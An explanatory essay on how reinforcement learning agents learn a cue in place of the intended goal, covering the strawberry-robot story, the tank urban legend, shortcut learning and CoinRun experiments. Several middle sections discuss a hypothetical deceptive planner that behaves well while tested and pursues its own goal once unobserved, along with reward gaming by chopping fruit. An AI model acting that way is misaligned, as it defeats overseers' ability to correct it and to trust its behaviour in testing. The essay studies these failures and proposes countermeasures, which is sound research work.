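# The strawberry robot and the metal bucket: how reinforcement learning agents learn a cue in place of the goal

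## The strawberry-picking robot and the terms needed to discuss it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers use it to train game players, robots and language models. One weakness is that, even when the scoring rule is right, a program can get a perfect score in training by following a feature of its surroundings that happens to accompany what the designers want. It may then keep following that feature when the two no longer occur together.

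A story about a strawberry-picking robot has become a common way to explain how an agent can learn a cue in place of the goal. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, told it in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022). Engineers put a robot in a strawberry patch, let it flail about, and reinforce its behaviour whenever strawberries end up in a metal bucket. In time it picks very well. But all its training was on a sunny day, so the robot may have learned to find the bucket by its gleam. Later someone sends it out in the evening, when the brightest thing around is a streetlight, and it throws the strawberries at the streetlight.

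The engineers then train the robot under all kinds of lighting, until it puts the strawberries in the bucket in any light. One day a man with a bulbous red nose wanders onto the field, and the robot tears off his nose and puts it in the bucket.

This second accident has a separate cause. The robot now finds the bucket reliably, but it can't tell strawberries from other red, roundish things. It had apparently learned to pick anything of that description, because only strawberries fit it among the things within reach during training. Varying the light corrected how the robot identified the bucket but not how it identified strawberries. Alexander's moral is that nobody can be sure of having accounted for every way the surroundings might vary. Because his story is invented, it can't show how much that matters in practice.

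The story is invented, and Alexander expects that a real system's mistaken goal would be stranger than flinging red things at lights. His post, dated 11 April 2022, explains a meme that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had shared the week before. The meme combines several claims from alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), and the robot illustrates the line "OOD behavior is unpredictable", where OOD stands for "out of distribution". The post then describes a craftier robot that hides its aim until the engineers stop watching, which requires further assumptions. The strawberry-picking robot is unrelated to Yudkowsky's own strawberry problem, the task of making two strawberries identical down to the cellular level, which he described in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018).

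Alexander took most of his ideas from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. In their toy example, which has doors instead of buckets, a program learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. It scores 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise, but in those mazes the rule "1 for reaching something red" would have produced the same scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the program might go to a blue door or, just as reliably, to the red objects. According to a footnote, it might also fail to do anything useful.

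### The vocabulary

The robot is an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings, presumably through a camera, and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. In most current systems the policy is stored in the numerical settings of a neural network, so nobody wrote the rule down or can simply read it off. The *reward* is the number the agent receives during training for what it does (say 1 for each strawberry in the bucket and 0 for anything else), and training changes the policy in ways that tend to raise that number.

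One run of the task is an *episode*. The robot starts with an empty bucket and picks for ten minutes, and then the engineers tip out the berries and start again. The *training distribution* is the range of situations that occur in training and how often each one occurs. For this robot, it may include thousands of plants and every possible position of the bucket, but only one kind of weather. It does not include dusk, so at dusk the robot is *out of distribution*.

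Reward changes the policy only during training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training is over, what the system does no longer depends on the objective that shaped it. A strawberry thrown at the streetlight would have earned a reward of 0 in training. But nobody is computing rewards that evening, and even if somebody were, the policy would not change until training resumed.

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue and what a correct reward function rewards, which here is getting strawberries into the bucket. Brightness is a *stand-in cue*, a feature that goes together with the intended goal during training and can guide behaviour in its place. A robot that follows the cue will look as if it had a *proxy goal*, such as "get strawberries to the brightest object", but an onlooker sees only the throws and has to infer any goal behind them.

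To find out which of the two a robot is following, one needs a *distinguishing episode*, in which following the cue and pursuing the intended goal lead to different results. The rewards for a single well-aimed throw show why sunny days are no use for this:

| What the robot aims at | Reward on a sunny day | Reward in the evening, streetlight on |
|---|---|---|
| The bucket | 1 | 1 |
| The brightest object in view | 1 | 0 |

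If the bucket is the brightest thing in every training episode, even a million sunny afternoons produce no difference in reward between the top row and the bottom one. A single evening episode, in which the bucket is not the brightest thing, does produce a difference. Similarly, an episode with the red-nosed man distinguishes "strawberry" from "red, roundish thing".

### Three ways to fail in a strawberry patch

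Suppose the farmer comes back after dark and finds the bucket empty. That alone doesn't tell her what went wrong.

Perhaps the camera image in dim light was unlike anything the policy had dealt with. The policy then sent nonsensical motor commands, and the arm jammed against the robot's own frame. This is a *capability failure*, in which the agent does nothing competent in the new situation. According to Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, earlier research on how agents cope with unfamiliar conditions had mostly looked at failures of this kind.

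The bucket may also be empty because the robot threw everything at the streetlight. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Langosco and colleagues first called it "objective robustness failure" and later adopted the current name from Shah and colleagues, whose *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning. The formal definitions differ, for instance on whether the agent must still be capable of the intended task, but they share the same basic idea. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes goal misgeneralization as behaviour that competently advances a high-level goal other than the intended one.

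Another fault would also leave the bucket full. In a second example from Alexander's post, the robot cuts the strawberries into little pieces so that it counts as having picked more of them. This is *reward misspecification*, in which the reward itself favors something the designers did not want. It can appear at noon in the middle of training, without dusk or a streetlight, and a more effective training procedure will only make it appear sooner. Alexander treats it as a nuisance that a programmer can fix fairly quickly after noticing it, provided the system is still weak and under control.

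It helps to name these failures separately because they need different fixes. If the robot cuts up fruit, the engineers have to change how they count, and evening practice won't help. If it throws at the lamp, the count was fine but the robot lacked evening practice. If the arm jams, better arm control may be enough, but that would only make a robot that throws at the lamp hit it more often. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes this last point about agents that plan using one learned model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. A more accurate model of the world should make such an agent less clumsy, but if its model of reward is systematically off, the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong thing.

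Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states. The difference is modest in a strawberry patch, but a robot with a jammed arm would not have endangered the man with the red nose.

Alexander's nose example is harder to classify than the lamp. If the robot is rewarded for strawberries in a bucket, as he says, then it gets nothing for a nose and has misgeneralized. But if the engineers count berries with a camera that tallies red lumps, the nose adds to the count and the reward is also at fault. Even a perfect berry count subtracts nothing for injuring a bystander, so a robot that knocked people over to reach more fruit would be doing what it was rewarded for. Anyone diagnosing a real system needs to know precisely what the reward measured, which published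 accounts don't always make clear.

Hubinger and colleagues draw slightly different distinctions. Their "outer alignment" problem is the gap between what the designers intend and the objective used in training, and the chopped strawberries are an example of it. Their "inner alignment" problem concerns "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that themselves search through possible plans for ones that score well on some internal objective. The problem is the gap between that internal objective and the one used in training. Alexander illustrates this second gap with the robot that throws strawberries at a streetlight. Strictly, that robot is an example only if it plans. A robot that threw strawberries at bright things by reflex would behave the same way, and "goal misgeneralization" can cover both because it describes behaviour.

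### The tank detector that had learned the weather

There is a similar, older story about image recognition. In the usual telling, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph woods with and without tanks, train the network on half of the pictures, and find that it sorts the other half perfectly. But the network does no better than chance on a new batch of photographs. Eventually someone notices that the photographer took the tank pictures on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell the weather apart instead of spotting tanks.

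The tank story probably never happened. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the fullest investigation, collects versions going back to the early 1990s and finds no original behind any of them. When people who tell the story cite a source, it is another retelling. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the kind of camera, the number of pictures, and whether it was sunny in the pictures of the tanks or in those of the empty woods. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version in 2011 that didn't involve the weather. In his version, someone had developed two rolls of film differently, and one set of prints came out darker.

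The earliest printed version of the story in Gwern's collection is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, repeated it in a book that year in nearly the same words, but without calling it a legend. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman searched separately for the story's origin. He considered an often reused set of test images but ruled it out because the 1992 article already has the story.

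Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a small network-like system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. By Kanal's later account, it worked well enough that the Army agency paying for it classified the final reports. He doesn't mention any embarrassing failure. The group's preparatory work also describes a processing step that removes overall brightness, so it isn't clear that their system could have relied on brightness. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin claims to be the source of the story. He writes that about fifty years earlier he heard a talk on a network that detected tanks. At the end he stood up and said that it had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he doesn't say that anybody checked.

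Gwern suggests that Fredkin was responding to the Philco-Ford work and that his objection became a finding as people retold it. That seems a good guess, but it relies on one man's memory after half a century and on a match between the talk and the project that no document confirms. The lack of any first-hand report since then is better evidence against the story than this account of its origin. The story still circulates as a lesson. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures, includes a copy of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011) under Incident 293, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", although the failure most likely didn't occur.

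Other cases are better attested. Gwern quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich on a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens came in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed them in alcohol, one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, in different patterns on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map (an image showing which parts of a picture influence the output) revealed that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects. Dietterich made this mistake even though he knew the tank story. Gwern also lists the Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War, which are closer to the strawberry robot because they acted on what they had learned. Their handlers trained them on Soviet tanks, and in the field the dogs sought out Soviet tanks over German ones, apparently because they recognised the fuel.

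Gwern doubts that a modern image network would fall for plain brightness. Engineers routinely standardise the brightness of images before training and then randomly lighten and darken copies, which makes brightness an unreliable cue. A robot whose vision system was trained this way might well ignore the bucket's gleam. However, this precaution is much the same as the engineers' second round of training in Alexander's story, and it would not stop the robot from mistaking a nose for a strawberry. Gwern also argues that such errors tend to limit themselves in an agent that keeps learning, since each mistake becomes a new counterexample. This is right as long as someone is still scoring the results and feeding them back, but Alexander's robot had finished its training before it ever saw the streetlight.

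The tank network only labels pictures, so its failures are harder to interpret than the robot's. When the labels are wrong, one can call it a bad tank detector or a perfectly good weather detector, and the Dreyfuses remarked that one could equally well say such a network had been using a different definition. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about supervised learning, which trains a system on labelled examples and makes it hard to separate the system's abilities from its goal. The two are easier to separate in an agent. The robot under the streetlight can still find ripe fruit, pick it undamaged, and hit what it throws at.

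## Why training can settle on the gleam, and what a night test shows

A robot that can do all that has learned nearly everything its engineers wanted except what to throw at. Training could still correct the target if aiming at the bucket sometimes earns more reward than aiming at the brightest object. Made-up numbers can illustrate how often that has to happen.

Suppose policy B aims at the bucket and policy L aims at the brightest object in view. A policy earns a reward of 1 for each successful episode and 0 for each failure. By day, both policies succeed in 90% of episodes. In the evening, B still succeeds in 90%, while L throws at the streetlight every time and earns nothing. If a share p of the training episodes takes place in the evening, B's average reward is 0.9 and L's is 0.9 × (1 − p).

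With no evening episodes (p = 0), the averages are equal. With one evening episode in a hundred (p = 0.01), L averages 0.891, 0.009 less than B. Luck can easily hide a gap that small. If each policy is run n times, the standard error of the difference between their averages (the typical error due to luck) is the square root of (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.891 × 0.109) / n. The gap is twice the standard error when n is about 9,240.

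| Share of evening episodes | L's average | Gap to B | Episodes of each policy for a gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | about 120 |
| 1% | 0.891 | 0.009 | about 9,240 |
| 0.1% | 0.8991 | 0.0009 | about 892,000 |

If the evenings are ten times rarer, the comparison takes nearly a hundred times longer. Two standard errors is also a lenient threshold, since the measured gap would still fall below it about half the time. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of the point, for training that only comes close to the best possible average.

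### What a single failed evening can teach

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that training uses only averages. Real training methods also use what the agent observed and did in each episode. L fails every evening episode, always with a dark picture and a lit streetlight, whereas B would fail three evenings in a row only once in a thousand tries. At p = 0.01, it takes about 300 episodes to get three evening ones, so someone who sorted the results by lighting could tell the policies apart long before the 9,000th episode.

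Training algorithms don't sort episodes like this, but many of them give surprising results extra weight by using the *advantage*, which is the return an action led to minus the average return the agent would expect in that situation: A = Q − V. Suppose the robot's estimate of V is 0.89 whatever the lighting. A successful throw then has an advantage of +0.11, and a throw at the streetlight has an advantage of −0.89, about eight times as large in magnitude. Ordinary daytime misses also score −0.89, and L has about ten of those for every evening failure. But the daytime misses are accidental errors of aim with no common cause, whereas the evening failures all make the robot less likely to throw at the streetlight in the dark.

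Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, works this out for a small corridor task. An agent has to fetch a key at one end and then open a door at the other, earning 1 if it arrives with the key and 0 without it. A practised agent nearly always has the key by the time it is next to the door, so it can move right without checking. Suau calculates the advantages for an agent that ignores the key and chooses the best action 90% of the time. Moving right has an advantage of 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it. The raw values of the two moves, 1 and 0, give no extra emphasis to the rare case of arriving without the key.

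His theorem gives the general rule, A = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃). P is how often a particular combination of situation and action occurs among those the agent treats as alike, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. More common combinations therefore count less. In his experiments, agents trained on advantages still succeeded when he started them next to the door without the key, but agents trained on raw values did not. The benefit disappeared when he rescaled the advantages within each batch of training data. Most versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm) do this rescaling, so an ordinary training run may not get the benefit.

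Rare episodes can therefore affect learning more than the averages suggest. Langosco and colleagues got a marked improvement in a video game by altering only 2% of the training levels. But when the robot gets a reward of 0 for throwing at the lamp, it can learn that the lamp was wrong, not that the bucket was right. If L throws at the lamp whenever it is dark, it never gets a reward for hitting the bucket in the dark. It needs some randomness in its throws, or some other way of trying the bucket, before it can learn the right target from the evening practice.

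### Why the gleam may win when both targets fit

If training contains no evenings, *inductive bias*, rather than the reward, determines whether the agent learns B or L. This is the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the training equally well.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Most people would use shape. The network used position, and when the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing. The outcome depends on the network as well as on the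 pictures. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have used this shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a *shortcut* if it works on the training data and on fresh data of the same kind but fails under different conditions. They suggest that networks learn shortcuts because they are easier to learn, and borrow the phrase "Principle of Least Effort" from linguistics. But they say that ease has no simple measure and depends on the network's architecture, the training data, the quantity that training minimises, and the procedure that minimises it. This list identifies where to look more than it explains why a shortcut is easier, and other researchers have tried to be more specific.

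Training may settle on the cue because it is easier to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They made artificial data containing two features and amplified one of them. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the amplified one, and they could prefer it even when it was less reliable. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

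Hermann and colleagues also derive a formula for a simplified two-layer network. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the strength of the feature's signal and μ increases with the feature's reliability. The value of μ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and about 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature's signal is more than about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation uses several approximations, so I would not rely on the exact ratio, but it shows how a strong signal can make up for lower reliability.

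In pictures, size alone can have this effect. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the answer, and a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide. In a set of bird pictures, the network relied on the background more than its reliability justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds shown against a mismatched background. The bucket's gleam is probably an available feature in the same sense. It produces large pixel values in the camera image, while the bucket's outline changes with the viewing angle and leaves may hide it.

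*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) compares the correct labels in several datasets with the labels that networks had in effect learned, as inferred from their predictions. The learned labels had higher availability than the correct ones. The paper's theory concerns linear networks, which Hermann and colleagues had found relatively unbiased, so the two studies may use "availability" in somewhat different senses.

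The network might also settle on the gleam because it learns that cue first. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) study networks that sort examples into classes by minimising cross-entropy, a standard measure of error. With two classes, the error on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence in the right answer. The example's influence on the next adjustment is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when the network is undecided (m = 0) and about 0.007 when m = 5. Once the gleam alone brings m to 5, each example has about a seventy-fifth of the influence it had at m = 0, so the network also learns less from it about the bucket's shape.

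Pezeshki and colleagues call this *gradient starvation*. The gradient is the signal used to adjust the network during training. They say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first weakens the network's final response to the second, and they prove that this happens in a simplified network with two interacting features. They illustrate it with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every game. A network can get every move in the book right by following the arrows, and after that, training does not push it to learn chess. They see the problem as the failure to learn chess, not the use of the arrows. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. After learning that a flash of light predicts food, an animal sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts it equally well.

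An experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues comes close to the case of p = 0.01. They trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in about 162,000 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387, or 0.85%, showed blond men. After standard training, the network was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% of the time on blond men, its worst group. The researchers then added a penalty that discourages extreme outputs, so that examples keep some influence on training after the network gets them right. Accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%, while the average fell to 91.6%. The rare photographs evidently contained enough information to correct most of the errors, but standard training made poor use of it. The penalty needed some tuning, with separate settings for each hair colour.

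Finally, the gleam may precede rewards more often than the bucket's outline does. If leaves hide the outline in a third of the episodes but the gleam still shows through, more successful throws will follow a visible gleam than a visible outline. The closest evidence is in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term "gradient starvation". It analyses a network that sees one feature in every example and another in only some, and finds that the more frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

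These studies all concern networks that learn from labelled examples, whereas the strawberry robot learns from rewards. Something similar to gradient starvation seems likely in reinforcement learning too. In Suau's corridor, the advantage of moving right with the key drops from 0.305 to 0.006 as the agent gets better, so it learns less and less from each success. But this is an analogy, and the proof by Pezeshki and colleagues covers only cross-entropy. *Goal Misgeneralization* points out that the random values a network starts with can also affect which solution it ends up with. A cue learned early can be useful, too. If the robot only ever works on sunny days, ignoring everything but the gleam may protect it from learning irrelevant details.

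### How an agent's habits create cues

In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour is a further source of misleading cues. Its actions determine what it sees next, whereas a collection of photographs stays the same whatever a network learns from it. As the agent settles into a routine, it sees a narrower range of situations.

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call the result *policy confounding*. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start of a maze, but can remember it, and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It earns 1 for the right goal, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step. Once the agent has learned to take an upper path after green and a lower path after purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because if it is on the upper path, the signal must have been green.

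To test this, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO could then no longer choose the correct goal. Their scores on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell because the agents had come to follow their usual paths so consistently in the ice-free training maze. That maze and its reward stayed the same throughout.

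Under the formal definition, a policy confounds the agent's summary of its situation when the expected reward, or the expectation about what comes next, depends on whether the agent reached that summary by following the policy or was put there by an intervention. For example, an agent following the best policy goes to the green goal only after a green signal, so it can expect a reward of +1 there. If someone places the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward may be +1 or −1.

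More varied experience helped. DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, coped with the ice when it kept its last 100,000 experiences, which included many from earlier, less skilled policies. With only the last 10,000, it developed the same bad habit. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the habit in this maze, but was not enough in the corridor with the key. These environments are all tiny grids designed to show the effect, so the results don't show how common it is in realistic settings. Suau and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents in more complex environments relied on timers, body postures or their own previous actions.

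Langosco and colleagues deliberately built the misleading correlations into their training environments, but in the maze with the coloured signal, the agent produces the correlation itself. This matters for the calculation with B and L because p may change with the robot's behaviour. Suppose the untrained robot often stands between the sun and the bucket, so that its shadow dulls the metal. A robot that aims at bright things will miss on those occasions, and each miss is a distinguishing episode in the middle of the day. The robot could respond by learning to recognise the bucket, but it could also learn to approach from an angle that keeps its shadow off the metal. In that case, p would fall towards zero while the robot still aimed at the gleam.

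### The night test

The obvious check is to put the robot next to a streetlight after dark and see where it throws the strawberries. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander has the programmers do this during training. If the robot is a bundle of reflexes, it throws the strawberries at the streetlight, and the programmers notice and train it not to. For such a robot, a few evenings are enough to tell B from L, because B gets the strawberries into the bucket on nine evenings out of ten and L never does.

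Alexander then imagines a robot that also aims to get strawberries to light sources, but can plan. It works out that if it throws them at the streetlight now, the programmers will change its goal, and fewer strawberries will reach light sources in the long run. So it uses the bucket during the test and throws them at streetlights once nobody is watching.

That takes much more than a learned cue. The robot needs an aim that extends beyond the current episode and the end of training, or it would have no reason to give up a throw today for throws next month. It has to know that it is in training, that people are judging its throws, and that a bad throw may change what it aims at. It must be able to plan by comparing the consequences of different throws and choosing between them. It also has to expect the supervision to end and recognise when it has. The robot in the original story can throw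 at a streetlight without meeting any of these conditions, which are much the same as those Hubinger and colleagues set out.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes the same problem using two very knowledgeable and intelligent systems. The *intended model* does the task as its designers want. The *deceptive model* pursues some other goal, but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave identically in training even if the reward is correct, so the reward can't determine which one training produces. In the strawberry patch, the deceptive model would average 0.9 just like B, whether evenings made up 1% of training or all of it. A thousand successful night tests would be strong evidence that the robot doesn't throw at lamps by reflex, but they would not make the intended model any more likely relative to the deceptive one.

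Alexander expects such planners because planning is useful. Considering options and choosing the best seems to help people with a wide range of tasks. It would be surprising if it didn't help artificial agents too, and a training process that keeps whatever performs well should eventually find it. Engineers set up the training and see what it produces, rather than directly choosing what kind of agent they get. Alexander also expects training to settle on the first goal that works reasonably well, much as evolution gave people a sex drive rather than a wish to spread their genes.

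This is a decent argument for planning but a weaker one for concealment. A robot can plan its route through a strawberry patch without knowing that it is in training, and knowing would hardly improve the score of a machine that only picks fruit. That awareness is more plausible in a system with broad knowledge of the world and of how people build systems like it. Alexander himself says that no law makes planners better than agents that act on instinct, and in April 2022 he knew of no full example of a trained system with its own internal search and objective. Agents built on language models, which can make and carry out long plans, have since come into wide use, so his observation is weaker evidence today.

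The order of development also matters. Evening practice that starts early may correct the aim at bright objects before the robot knows enough to hide it, but the correction may come too late if the robot first meets a streetlight after it has become a capable planner with a settled aim. It is also unclear whether a planner that understands what its designers want would adopt that as its goal. Both goals earn the same reward, so the answer again depends on the inductive bias. The research on easy cues doesn't settle the question, because it deals with features such as colour, position and size, and none of the experiments involved a system that could know it was in training.

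Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its behaviour. By that rule, the natural conclusion is that a robot that passes the night test has learned to find the bucket in the dark. This is sensible for a fruit picker. The rule is less helpful for a very capable system, because one that was successfully concealing something would behave exactly as the simpler explanation predicts.

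One proposal that Alexander discusses is to reward the robot only for what it does within a short period, such as its first hour, in the hope that it won't care about anything after that. If that worked, the robot would have no reason to behave well today in order to misbehave next week. But he doubts that short-sighted training reliably produces short-sighted agents. Evolution can't reward or punish people for anything that happens after they die, he argues, yet they still build for posterity.

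*Goal Misgeneralization* suggests looking for evidence beyond behaviour. A deceptive model has to represent somewhere that its designers would object to its goal, or it would have no reason to deceive them. Interpretability methods, which examine the computation inside a network, might detect that knowledge and allow training to penalise it. Another approach is to have AI systems help evaluate one another, for example by rewarding each for exposing flaws in the other's behaviour. Neither is a complete solution, and training against an interpretability tool might produce a model whose deception the tool can't detect.

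## CoinRun: when a direction replaces the coin

An agent trained to play a simple video game doesn't know that researchers are testing it, so they can change the game and take its behavior at face value. The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from such a test in a platform game called CoinRun.

In CoinRun, a small figure starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end, next to a wall. It must jump over lava and buzzsaws and dodge enemies that move back and forth. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level. Dying or running out of time earns 0. The game generates each level's layout at random, which stops an agent from memorising a route, but it always puts the coin at the right end. Getting the coin and getting to the right end therefore earn the same reward in every training level, just as aiming at the bucket and aiming at the brightest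 object do on a sunny day.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later revised as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. They used PPO and a network without memory, which chooses each action from a single frame. Then they gave the agent new levels with the coin at a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin and continued to the right end of the level.

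The layouts of the test levels were also new to the agent, but it coped with them because it had trained on so many others. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of training on more levels, leaving the coin in its usual place. Agents trained on only 100 levels completed 62% to 64% of new ones, while agents trained on 100,000 completed more than 99%. With too few training levels, moving the coin would have revealed little, because the agent would often have died before its choice of target made any difference.

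### How many coins the agent hits by accident

The coin often lies on the way to the right end, so an agent that ignores coins still collects many of them. Judging by its score alone, it could seem to be seeking coins with mediocre success. Interpreting the score requires knowing how many coins the agent would get without looking for them.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has memory. They trained ten agents from different random starting values and tested each on 1,000 levels. These agents also ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the coin invisible, the average reward stayed nearly the same. An agent can't steer towards a coin it can't see, so the agents had probably collected nearly all the visible coins by accident too.

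*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used another baseline, a script that uses no input from the screen and alternates at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. Over 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the paper's trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the script got it in 55.50%.

With this many levels, luck can't explain a gap of 3.63 percentage points. But the trained agent also avoids lava and monsters and gets stuck less often, and Armstrong and colleagues think this explains its lead. In one level they show, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is in plain view behind the agent. Their percentages can't be compared with the scores in the original experiment because it used a different baseline.

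### Right, the wall, or the coin

An agent that runs past the coin might be heading for the wall at the end of the level, or it might be moving right. In an ordinary level, either behavior takes it to the end wall. Koch and colleagues distinguished between them by making that wall passable.

| What the agent is after | Coin in the middle of the level | End wall that the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|
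| The coin | Collects the coin | Goes to the coin, wherever it is |
| The wall | Runs on to the wall | Stays at the wall, or comes back to it |
| Moving right | Runs on to the wall | Passes through and keeps going |

The agent reached the passable wall 114 times and went through it every time. Any tendency to stop there must have been weak, because an agent with a 2.6% chance of stopping each time would have only about a 5% chance of going through 114 times in a row.

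But part of the same agent had learned about the wall. PPO trains two functions together. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses all the actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation. PPO uses this estimate, V, to calculate advantages during training. In this agent, the actor and the critic are separate small networks that take their input from one larger network, which processes the image.

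To find out what the critic responds to, Koch and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they allow that the coin might still matter somewhat. The image comparison is the clearer evidence, since such pixel maps are hard to interpret.

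In a typical run with the passable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just left of the wall, but the agent walked through it and kept going. Koch and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned "move to the wall" and the actor "move right", and that neither had learned "move to the coin". They call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

They attribute the difference to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic. These biases plausibly arise because the two have to produce different outputs. The critic has to predict a reward that is multiplied by 0.999 for every step of delay. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in k steps, the correct estimate is 10 × 0.999^k, which is about 9.05 at 100 steps and 9.90 at 10. The critic therefore needs some sign of how close the end is, and the wall is a large and reliable one.

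The actor only has to choose the next button. Some form of "right" is usually the best choice whether the coin is near or far, so knowing the distance adds little. No training level continued beyond the wall, so the actor never had to learn to stop there. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tests it directly.

Koch and colleagues give a similar reason why the agent learned to run right instead of heading for the coin. They suggest that running right is a simple rule to express in actions, whereas heading for the coin requires the agent to find it in the picture. They say the same of a maze agent that learned to go to a corner instead of to the cheese. Going by Hermann and colleagues' findings on feature size, the coin would also be less available to a network than the wall or the ground because it is small.

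Checking the critic may therefore not be enough to predict what an agent will do. Koch and colleagues note that if the actor and critic can differ like this, an agent might pursue the wrong goal even though its critic has learned the correct values.

### The coin inside the network

A year before anyone published the moved-coin test, Hilton and colleagues looked inside a network trained on ordinary CoinRun that failed only about one level in 200. They took a middle layer of the network, grouped its signals into a small number of features, and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate. Several features corresponded to objects in the game, including buzzsaws, enemies and coins.

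They tested this reading by manually editing the network to blind it to one kind of object at a time. After they removed its feature for buzzsaws, the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. The unedited network lost 32.20% of levels when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the edited one must have kept some other way of detecting them. A second edit, to blind the network to enemies moving left, raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%.

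They did not make this edit for the coin. In ordinary levels, the edit would probably have changed very little, since an agent that runs right reaches the coin whether or not it sees it. That result would have suggested that the agent did not need its coin feature to win.

The network also once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, which raised the critic's estimate of success from 95% to 98% for a single time step. The shape was next to a wall. In hindsight, the network may have recognised coins partly by the wall beside them, since it had never seen a coin anywhere else.

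The same published network also runs past a moved coin to the right end of the level, so finding a feature that responds to coins, even one that affects the critic, didn't show that the agent's behaviour depended on coins. Testing that would have required changing the coin itself. The test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the speed indicator used in training, so moving the coin was not the only change.

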